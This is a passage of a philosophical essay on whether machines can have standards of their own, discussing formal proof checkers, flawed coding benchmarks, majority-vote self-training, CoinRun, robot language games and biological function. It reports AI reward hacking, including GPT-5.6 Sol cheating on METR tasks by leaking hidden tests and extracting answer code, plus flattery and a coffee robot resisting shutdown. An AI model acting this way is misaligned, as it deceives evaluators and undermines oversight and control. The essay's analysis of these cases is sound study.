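The arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that for every N there is some number p such that, if p is a prime greater than N, then p + 2 is prime. This looks similar to the twin prime conjecture, but it can be proved in a line or two by choosing p = 4 for every N. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" part is false, and in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The checker accepts the proof, and the model gets a reward of 1 without having shown anything about twin primes.

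The checker worked correctly, because the proof is valid for the formula it received. The same error could even produce a proof of an apparent falsehood. If the translator had tried to say that there are infinitely many even primes, and had again used an arrow, choosing p = 4 would prove the formula, although 2 is the only even prime.

A bad translation can also make a true claim impossible to prove. In ordinary arithmetic, if you subtract a number and then add it back, you end up where you started. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative. Adding 5 back then gives 5 instead of 3. A translator who forgets this will write a claim that is false in Lean, and even a model that is good at mathematics will get no reward because it cannot prove the claim.

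Programs can help find such mistakes. If the twin prime formula is right, it should imply that there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000, and the version with the arrow doesn't. But whoever runs that check has to know what the original question implies. The mathematician alone doesn't decide what the question means, because "infinitely many twin primes" has an established meaning in mathematics, and she could have mistranslated it herself. Her purposes explain why she is asking about twin primes, but the established meaning makes the formula with the arrow a mistranslation.

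### When the tests are wrong

Translation errors of this kind are common in software tests. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified compares models on real faults reported in popular open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone. Others already pass and should still pass if the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

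OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark had too many bad tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 (59.4%).

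In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, because they checked for details that a correct fix didn't need. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of the data types that programmers had written in their code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A model could make the tool work perfectly and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things that weren't in the description. One set of tests came from a change that had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

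These failures would have counted against the model, although the fault lay with whoever paired the test with the description. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no one could pass any of the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, so the models may have had little room left to improve. The 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, which were more likely to have bad tests.

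Some models had information about the real projects that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. The model's reasoning cited a later version of the real project, which had added a setting of this name. The model's code passed the tests partly because it had memorized what the programmers had done.

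OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

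The two reviews used the same tasks and categories, but their totals differed by 49. They disagreed most about tests that check too little and can therefore pass an incomplete fix. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Whether a fix is complete depends on how much the description asked for, and competent readers can disagree about that. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its own models fail, but it also reported faults that made models look better than they were.

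Between the two audits, OpenAI also changed its term for these problems from tests that were too wide to "underspecified prompts", which moves the error from the test to the description. But a mismatch between a test and a description doesn't determine which of them is wrong. If whoever set the task wanted all three faults in the mathematical function fixed, the description was too short. If they wanted only one fixed, the test checked too much.

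The flaws also don't mean that the programmers who wrote these tests did a bad job. As OpenAI points out, they wrote them to check one change to their own project, not to define every acceptable solution. A test that required a function to have a particular name might work well for a project whose other code used that name, but badly for a company that wanted to know whether a model could fix the fault. Like Dennett's coin detector in Panama, the same test was being judged by a new standard.

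### Eleven hours or more than 270

A model can also pass a test in a way the test's designers didn't intend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied the solutions from records of the projects' past changes. Whether copying counts as success depends on whether the task was to produce working code or to work out the fix independently.

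An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on such a decision. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of the tasks the model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

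METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

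| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model did the same things in all three rows, and the results differ only because METR scored its cheating differently. Leaving out the cheating attempts was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. That is why the upper end of the second interval is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

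METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

METR had good reasons for counting cheating as failure: people who use time horizons want to know how much work a model could do for them, and most real jobs have no hidden copy of the answer to find. But someone looking for weaknesses in testing software might reasonably count the same attempts as successes. METR notes that the wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

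Whether the model extracted the hidden source code is still a fact about what it did, and once METR has chosen a rule, arithmetic gives the time horizon. METR could not have made the estimate 270 hours under its usual rule by preferring a higher number. METR's purpose affects the result earlier, when it decides which methods count as solving a task.

### What people still decide

People don't decide a verifier's individual verdicts, even if they set it up. For example, a proof checker may accept a proof that a claim is false when a mathematician is sure the claim is true. She can question how the claim was translated into formal language or reject an axiom, but she cannot make the proof invalid by wanting a different result.

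People still choose the question, put it into exact terms and decide which methods are allowed. When an output fails, they must also decide whether the fault is in the output or the test. Programs can do more and more of this work, and some systems write their own tests. In OpenAI's second audit, the engineers agreed with the agents about the problems the agents had flagged in 74% of cases, but both groups were comparing the tests with a request that somebody had made.

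People have to check the tests, but that doesn't prove they are the source of the standard. Cardiologists decide whether a heart is working properly, and they sometimes disagree, but it doesn't follow that a heart's function comes from cardiologists. When engineers find that a test rejects a correct fix, they have discovered something about the test. The audits are therefore only indirect evidence that people supply the standards. The better evidence is that, in these cases, the engineers were comparing the tests with descriptions that people had written because they wanted their software to work.

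Training with a verifier can also select for something the developers didn't want. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of formal claims, half of which contain the mistake with the arrow. The model will often earn a reward by looking for a number that makes the "if" part false, so training will strengthen that habit. If the habit persists because it earns rewards, it has a selected function that nobody at the company wanted, like the habit of citing journals to please hurried raters.

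## Can standards emerge among machines without a person choosing them?

A model that learns to exploit mistranslated formulas does something nobody wanted, but people still wrote the formulas and the checker. Some researchers have tried to leave more of this work to machines. They have let robots invent their own words, rewarded a language model when its answers agreed with each other, and had a model set its own exercises. Other experiments have produced agents that seem to pursue goals their designers never had in mind. If one of these systems can fail by a standard that no person chose, people don't supply every standard for machines. But people contributed to all of these systems, so the answer depends on what they contributed.

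### Robots that invent words

The AI researcher Luc Steels spent years getting robots to develop languages of their own. In the naming game, which *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* describes, a speaker tries to identify an object for a hearer by using words, and at first the robots can also point. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*, describes a close relative of this game in which robots talk about colours. They start with no words and no colour categories. A round goes like this:

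1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it, and one of them becomes the speaker at random.
2. The speaker picks a sample, say the red one, and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one around that colour.
3. The speaker utters its word for the category. If it has no word yet, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
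4. The hearer finds the category that it links with this word and points to the sample that fits.
5. If that is the sample the speaker picked, the round is a success. Both robots raise the score of the link between the word and the category, and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. A hearer that didn't know the word uses the feedback to guess what it means.

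At first, different robots have different words for the same colour. Suppose "wabado" happens to have a few more early successes than "bolima". The robots then use it more often, which gives it more chances to succeed, until nearly all of them use it for red. In an experiment with 20 agents, the agents eventually succeeded in almost every round, and their colour categories became more alike. Agents that practised telling colours apart without talking about them ended up with categories that varied much more from one agent to another.

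Steels compares these robots with Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. Shakey's designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed in those meanings, so Steels accepts that they came from people. He thinks the same is true of robots that learn words from labelled examples, because a person chooses the examples and takes the words from a human language. In the colour game, nobody supplies the words or the categories. Steels concludes that AI researchers have solved the symbol grounding problem.

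The game seems to create a standard that no person chose. Steels mentions that new agents joining an established group tend to learn its existing language. A newcomer that used "bolima" for red would be using the wrong word, although no experimenter decided what red should be called. An experimenter who thought "wabado" meant orange would also be wrong.

But people decided that a round succeeds when the hearer points to the speaker's sample, and they wrote the rule that raises a word's score when this happens. If they had reversed the rule, the robots would have kept the words that misled their partners. People also wrote the script for each round and chose the samples. Steels notes that when the table holds only blue samples, the robots come to make very fine distinctions among blues.

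In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) complains that Steels defines success from outside, and he asks "'success' to whom?" In the discussion printed with Steels's paper, someone raised a similar question by asking what the agents gain by using words in the same way. Steels answered that communication would otherwise fail. That explains why shared words help the robots to play the game, but not why playing it well matters to them.

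A teacher might tell a class to invent a secret language and give a sweet to every pair who pass on a message. The teacher chose the game and the reward, but the children's usage determines what their words mean, and the teacher may never find out. Steels's robots are in a similar position, although they don't want a reward. People chose that the words should work, but the history of the game determined what each word was for. On Shea's theory, that history can give "wabado" the function of directing a hearer to red things, since the robots kept the word because it did this.

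### Starting from nothing

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a much stricter test, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A machine solves the grounding problem only if it develops the meanings of its symbols from scratch, without anyone building meanings into it beforehand or supplying them from outside. The machine may have sensors, algorithms and other resources, as long as these don't already carry meaning. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposed solutions and concluded that none met the condition.

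One of the eight was Harnad's proposal that a network could learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from other things. Taddeo and Floridi object that if people choose the network's training examples and correct its answers, its meanings come from those people. If the network looks for patterns without correction, people still have to build in a bias towards the right sort of pattern and check afterwards whether the patterns make sense.

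The colour game avoids some of these problems. Nobody labels the colours, and the robots' own successes and failures serve as the check. But the scoring rule defines success, and Müller reports that Floridi rejects other systems because they have a built-in marker of success.

Müller argues that no system could meet Floridi and Taddeo's condition. He says a system without goals doesn't try to do anything, and nothing it does is better or worse than anything else. But the condition seems to rule out both built-in goals and goals that come from outside. Müller applies this to Floridi and Taddeo's own solution, in which a machine's symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany its actions, such as following a wall. If the machine has the goal of following the wall, it breaks the condition. If it has no goals, Müller sees no more meaning in what it does than in a sunflower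 turning towards the sun.

The condition is also too strict for animals. Müller points out that a species might develop symbols over many generations, but its members would then be born with some of what they needed, which the condition forbids. A frog inherits the signal it uses to detect flies, so if inherited equipment disqualifies a robot, it should disqualify the frog too. The condition helps identify what people put into a machine, but failing it doesn't show that the machine's standards belong to those people.

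Twenty years after the review, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) applied the same concern to language models in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that these models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can read reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a model, which turns the prompt into tokens and produces more tokens for the person to interpret. People who write about snow have seen it or learned about it from others who have. The model has only what they wrote, and its users supply the meaning of what it produces. It can therefore give good answers about snow without having connected the word to the thing it refers to.

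They also define success. Let P_AI(h) be the set of claims that a person in situation h finds in the model's output, and let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable texts in the same situation. The output succeeds if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. An Air Canada chatbot failed this test by inventing a refund policy that the company's documents didn't contain. A support chatbot for the payments company Klarna failed it in a different way, by answering a question about writing Python code. The answer was correct, but the chatbot's official sources covered only Klarna's services.

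Klarna's chatbot failed only because of the job the company had given it, since the same answer would have been fine from a programming assistant. A model that repeats a mistake from the texts that count as reliable, however, succeeds. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that they measure outputs against a human benchmark and not directly against the world. That may be sensible for deciding when to rely on a model, but it can't support the claim that all standards for models come from people, because it assumes from the outset that the standard is what people could conclude.

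Unlike language models, Steels's robots have no human texts to draw on, but they can use a camera to check whether the sample in front of them is red. Floridi and colleagues would deny that the robots have grounded their words, because they think cameras give a machine representations of the world and not experience of it. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of experience, as it was for Cojocariu. The robots aren't borrowing meaning in the way language models are said to, because their link between "wabado" and red doesn't depend on anything a person wrote about red.

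### When the majority is wrong

A language model can also grade its own work. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which the model answers the same question many times and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. This is reasonable because the most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains. According to *TTRL*, this kind of training can make a model more accurate than the votes it learned from, and nearly as accurate as a model trained with the correct answers. These gains need careful interpretation, however, because in the experiments with spurious rewards, Qwen gained nearly as much from random rewards as from a vote.

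Suppose the question is how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 contain the digit 7. Ten of them end in 7 and ten run from 70 to 79, but 77 belongs to both groups, so the answer is 19. It is easy to forget about 77 and say 20. Here are five attempts by an imaginary model:

| Attempt | Answer | Reward for agreeing with the majority | Reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
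| 2 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The vote rewards exactly the wrong attempts. Under the formula for reward-based training given earlier, if the odds of 20 against 19 start at 3 to 2 and β is 0.5, training that reaches the optimum raises them to about 11 to 1. The model's answers are then much more consistent but much less accurate, and its next vote will probably be close to unanimous.

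A bigger vote would make things worse. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts give the answer 20, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. With a 60% chance, the figures are 68% and 98%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result for questions with two possible answers. If m is the number of votes and the chance of a right answer is at least γ below one half, the majority is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). With 101 votes and a 40% chance, that probability is at least about 87%.

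A large majority looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is generally no way to tell which without some outside source of correction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a related proof that rewarding the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is false.

A model trained on majority votes can be rewarded for a wrong answer even when its reasoning is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained this way on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and on another question it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer, and it got the full reward because all its other attempts also ended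 in 0.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found a sharp decline when three Qwen models trained on mathematics problems with majority votes. A method that also used rephrased versions of the problems remained stable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular false answer can gain votes from one round to the next, and how checking answers with an outside tool can break the cycle. Training on votes doesn't always collapse, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when votes can replace verification, and says it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

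Answering 0 to everything is a kind of convention, like calling red "wabado". Agreement can make "wabado" the right word for red because any other word would have worked as well, but it can't change how much sugar the solution needs. Majority voting can therefore create a standard for what to call things, but the facts remain the standard for what is true.

The researchers supplied the questions and a rule that rewards agreement among the model's answers. They chose agreement because they expected it to indicate truth, and they call the result a collapse because it didn't. The model that always answers 0 gets a perfect score under that rule. If its habit persists because identical answers earn rewards, then the habit has a selected function that nobody wanted, which is to match the model's other answers.

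### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a model more independence by having it write the questions as well as answer them. They used Python, a programming language, to check its work. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program doubles every number in a list and then reverses the list, the input [1, 2, 3] produces [6, 4, 2]. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples.

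The same model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes an exercise, and the software runs the code to check that it works and to find out the result. As the solver, the model then attempts the exercise several times and earns 1 for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

An exercise gets no reward if the solver always or never gets it right. Otherwise, the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest exercises that the solver can still sometimes manage, although Zhao and colleagues say that exercises of moderate difficulty get the most. If the solver gets an exercise right in four of eight attempts, the reward is 0.5. If it succeeds only once, the reward is 0.875.

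After training, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model improved by an average of 10.9 percentage points on mathematics tests, and the coding version improved by 15.2. Zhao and colleagues report that their best system beat earlier ones by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding, although those had learned from tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

The name "Absolute Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from human text, and those that started stronger gained more. Researchers also chose the three kinds of exercise and both reward formulas, and other people had decided what each Python instruction does. No person chose the individual exercises, however. As the solver improves, an exercise that used to be valuable becomes too easy, so whether an exercise is good depends partly on the model's current ability.

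Unlike a majority vote, Python can expose an error that the model makes every time. If all eight attempts predict [2, 4, 6] for the example above, all eight earn 0. However, training can't have selected for the better mathematics scores, because no mathematics test contributed to the reward. It strengthened habits that solved the model's own coding exercises, and some of these also helped with mathematics. People then judged the result by tests that mattered to them.

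### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a well-known example of an agent that seemed to have acquired a goal by accident. They trained it to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent could still get through the level skillfully, but it ran to the end even if that meant leaving the coin behind.

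The agent failed by its designers' standard, since they wanted it to get the coin. It also failed by the standard of its reward, which came from the coin. But it reached the end of the level, and if that was its goal, it succeeded.

The history of its training doesn't clearly support this more flattering description. The agent learned to run to the end because there was a coin there, and reaching the end without one never earned a reward. If the designers had made the levels continue past the coin, the rewards would have been the same. So on Shea's theory, getting the coin is the outcome that explains the habit. An agent that arrives without the coin has failed by the standard of its own training, much as a frog fails when it swallows a pellet. On this reading, training gave the agent the standard its designers wanted but an unreliable way of meeting it. The model that learned to cite journals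 for hurried raters is different, because the citations themselves earned the reward.

A follower of Dennett could reply that the agent's history doesn't matter, and that the goal of reaching the end best predicts what it does. But the goals of moving right as far as possible and of touching the final wall predict the same behaviour in every ordinary level. As with Kripke's adding machine, a finite record fits many rules. Researchers could rule out some of these goals by building levels that end on the left or at the top.

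### Would it still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more general way to find out what an agent is trying to achieve. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money, but not to destroy the car.

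Some actions have several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and perhaps none of these would be enough alone. If just one of these outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make not giving just as good. The charity's newsletter isn't in the set, even though she will receive it.

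In CoinRun, one could give the agent the coin at the start and let the level continue. If the agent still ran to the end, getting the coin wouldn't be its reason for running. One could then start the agent at the end of the level. If it stayed there, that would be some evidence that it was trying to reach the end. If it kept pushing against the wall, it might have no goal, only a habit of moving right.

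Behaviour can have a standard even if it fails this sort of test. A greylag goose uses its bill to roll a stray egg back to its nest, and if someone removes the egg partway, the goose often completes the movement anyway. This part of its behaviour doesn't look like a means to an end that the goose has in mind, but the movement still has the selected function of retrieving eggs. Selected functions and intentions can therefore provide different standards for the same behaviour, and an experiment that detects one may miss the other.

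Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to language models. To test whether a model flatters users to win approval, for example, researchers could tell it that the user has already given it the highest rating. If it then became more critical, approval would look like one of its reasons for flattering. But the model might instead be imitating people, who write more frankly when they have nothing to gain. A better experiment would vary what the model could gain in many ways, including some that people rarely write about. Even then, behaviour may not reveal the model's intentions, because Ward and colleagues' behavioural test matches their full definition only for an agent that does as well as it can in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only to do better by its own standards.

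The test can show what an agent is pursuing, but not where its goal came from. One of Ward and colleagues' examples is a robot designed to fetch coffee. It intends to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. Its designers may never have considered that someone might switch it off. But the robot resists only so that it can fetch the coffee, and would have no reason to resist if the coffee were guaranteed. So a goal that nobody intended can depend entirely on a goal the designers chose.

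Unintended goals show that designers don't fully control what they build, but that isn't enough to make a standard the system's own. A bridge may sway in ways its engineers never intended, yet swaying isn't its goal. Better evidence would be an agent that finds new routes to the same outcome when the old ones are blocked, detects when it has missed the outcome and tries again, and stops once it has succeeded. Evidence that the agent's behaviour persisted because it led to this outcome, and not because it led to something else that people were rewarding, would also help.

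The coffee robot might pass many of these tests. If its owner gave up coffee, it would keep looking for beans, and every cup it made would succeed by the robot's own guiding standard even though the owner found it a nuisance. It is harder to say whether running out of beans would be bad for the robot or only for someone who wanted coffee.

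## Must something be at stake for the system itself?

Some philosophers think a failure belongs to a system only if failing is bad for that system. A squirrel that runs out of nuts in January has a problem of its own, but a coffee robot that runs out of beans may not. Nothing is bad for a calculator, so on this view its wrong sums are a problem for its users. The same would be true of a language model that names the wrong capital.

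On this view, training might give a model's internal states functions, but that history isn't enough to give the model standards of its own, because the model would lose nothing when those states failed. The view also suggests that a machine could be built with such standards by giving it something to lose.

### Machines that don't care

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* explain that some of what people say makes sense only to someone whose sense of self can suffer through guilt, shame or embarrassment. Haugeland thought that a translator would have to understand why an incident was embarrassing to translate an account of it into German.

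This has held up poorly as a prediction about what computers could do, because current language models translate such stories well. It is still plausible as a point about ownership. A human translator who spoils the story at a public reading may be embarrassed, but a model that makes the same mistake has no reason to be.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed the complaint in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes reckoning, the processing of representations, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world they represent. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it had. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, and he would look for the mistake. Smith thinks that a system able to do this must care about getting things right and must face "real-world threats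 to which the system is vulnerable".

The coffee cup example shows that good judgment includes a readiness to distrust one's own representations. But Smith would come to no harm if he believed the cup had jumped, so the example doesn't show that judgment depends on danger. Danger doesn't guarantee judgment either, since a snail crossing a road is vulnerable to cars but has no commitment to the truth about them. And people care about many things that can't hurt them. A historian may badly want to get the date of a medieval battle right even if nobody will ever check it.

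Anyone who thinks caring depends on vulnerability therefore needs to explain how vulnerability leads to caring. The most detailed attempts start with organisms much simpler than humans.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Teleosemantics identifies a heart's function by what hearts did for the animal's ancestors. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that this leaves out what the heart does for the animal that has it now. But if any contribution to what a system does can count as a function, there will be far too many functions. Mossio and his colleagues want a theory that explains both why a part exists and what it currently contributes.

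Their solution relies on what they call organisational closure. A system has it if its activity helps to maintain the conditions that this activity needs. On their account, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions, which a heart does:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the whole. The heart circulates blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and takes waste away.
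2. The organisation of the whole produces and maintains the part. Without the rest of the body, there would soon be no heart.
3. The whole produces distinct structures that contribute in different ways. The body also makes lungs and kidneys, which do other jobs.

Mossio and colleagues argue that this makes standards part of nature. The system must behave in a certain way or it will cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the norms for its activity. A part can have a function even if the system could survive without it. For example, eyesight helps an animal that hunts by sight to maintain its way of life, though the animal might be able to live another way if it went blind.

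The organisational account and teleosemantics differ on some of the earlier cases. Swampman, the duplicate person created by lightning, has no selected functions because he has no history. On the organisational account, though, his heart would have a function almost immediately, once it began to maintain the body that maintains it. A trained language model is the opposite case. It has a long history of training, but answering "Warsaw" does nothing to preserve the numbers that produced the answer, which stay in the computer's memory whether the model is right, wrong or idle.

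### A bacterium and a candle flame

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It has receptors for certain sugars, and its chemistry in effect compares the current concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium swims for longer before it tumbles again. Its runs towards sugar are therefore longer, and it gradually reaches the sugar.

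Sugar fuels the reactions that rebuild the bacterium, including its receptors. So if a damaged receptor makes the bacterium tumble at the wrong times and drift away from the sugar, the bacterium has failed by a standard that depends on what it needs. This is true even if nobody wants the bacterium to live. Bacteria can also fail when every part responds normally. They will swim towards some substances they can't use as food, and one that spends its energy doing so has made something like a mistake.

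"Autopoiesis" is the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's word for the way a living system continually produces its own parts. A system either does this or it doesn't, and a starving bacterium does it as well as a well-fed one. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore thought autopoiesis alone couldn't explain why the starving one is worse off. He added a second requirement, which he called adaptivity. The system must respond differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limits beyond which it would fall apart, and act to stay within them. Its condition can then be better or worse while it is still alive.

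The bacterium meets this requirement only roughly. Much of its swimming depends on what its receptors detect outside the cell rather than on how much fuel it has left, although *E. coli* also has a sensor that responds to changes in its energy supply. Still, its swimming tends to keep it from starving.

A candle flame is the usual counterexample to the idea that maintaining itself is enough to give a system a standard of success and failure. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises its wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. Yet most people would say that a flame that goes out has failed only if someone needed the light.

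Mossio and colleagues accept that a flame has closure but deny that its parts have functions, because it doesn't meet their third condition. They argue that all its chemical components contribute to one overall pattern, whereas a cell makes a membrane to keep its contents at the right concentrations and DNA to serve as a template for its proteins. But a candle flame also produces different structures in different places, and each helps sustain it in its own way. It melts a pool of wax, which supplies the wick, and creates an air current, which supplies oxygen. Critics have argued that how many such structures investigators find depends partly on how they choose to describe the system. If so, people's choices help determine which systems have functions, which the theory was meant to avoid.

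The answer also concerns only the functions of parts. Mossio and colleagues say that closure makes an activity subject to a norm, and a flame has closure. It seems to follow that a flame ought to keep burning, even if no part of it has the function of helping it do so.

Di Paolo's requirement deals with the flame better. A flame cannot detect a draught that might blow it out, or move or shelter from it. It does have some stabilising feedback, since a flame that grows too large may burn vapour faster than the wick can supply it, and then shrink. But this feedback is part of the burning, while the bacterium has separate machinery that changes what it does when conditions change. The distinction may be a matter of degree, but it gives the theory a reason to treat the two cases differently.

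### Building a machine with needs

A theory of animal learning shows how needs could become part of a machine. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get rewards but not why anything is rewarding. They propose an answer based on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. In their account, a reward is whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state, or set point.

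The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set point:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of one bodily variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and Σ means adding up the results for all the variables. The numbers n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. If an outcome changes the variables by K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose blood sugar is the only variable, its set point is 5, and each snack raises it by 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

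| Blood sugar before | Blood sugar after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same snack is worth most to the hungriest animal and counts as a punishment when the animal is already full. Its value also depends on the animal's other needs. If an animal with a blood sugar of 3 is also two units too cold, the first snack is worth only about 1.5, because much of the total drive remains after eating.

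Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks these rewards will also keep its body as stable as it can, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step and so on, the total reward over an unlimited series of steps is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

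The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the drives that follow. If γ were 1, a finite series of rewards would add up to D₀ minus the final drive. An animal that nearly froze on the way would then do as well as one that stayed warm throughout.

The theory also explains an older experiment with alcohol, which lowers an animal's body temperature. When researchers gave animals a signal before each daily injection, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to warm itself when it receives the signal because this keeps it nearer the set point. On the ninth day, the animals' bodies in effect wrongly predicted alcohol, and the animals became too warm. Because the animals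 needed a stable temperature, that prediction could be right or wrong, and being wrong was bad for them.

Later work, including *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, combines the same idea with deep learning. But a simulated agent doesn't starve when its blood sugar is zero, because its blood sugar is only a number in the program.

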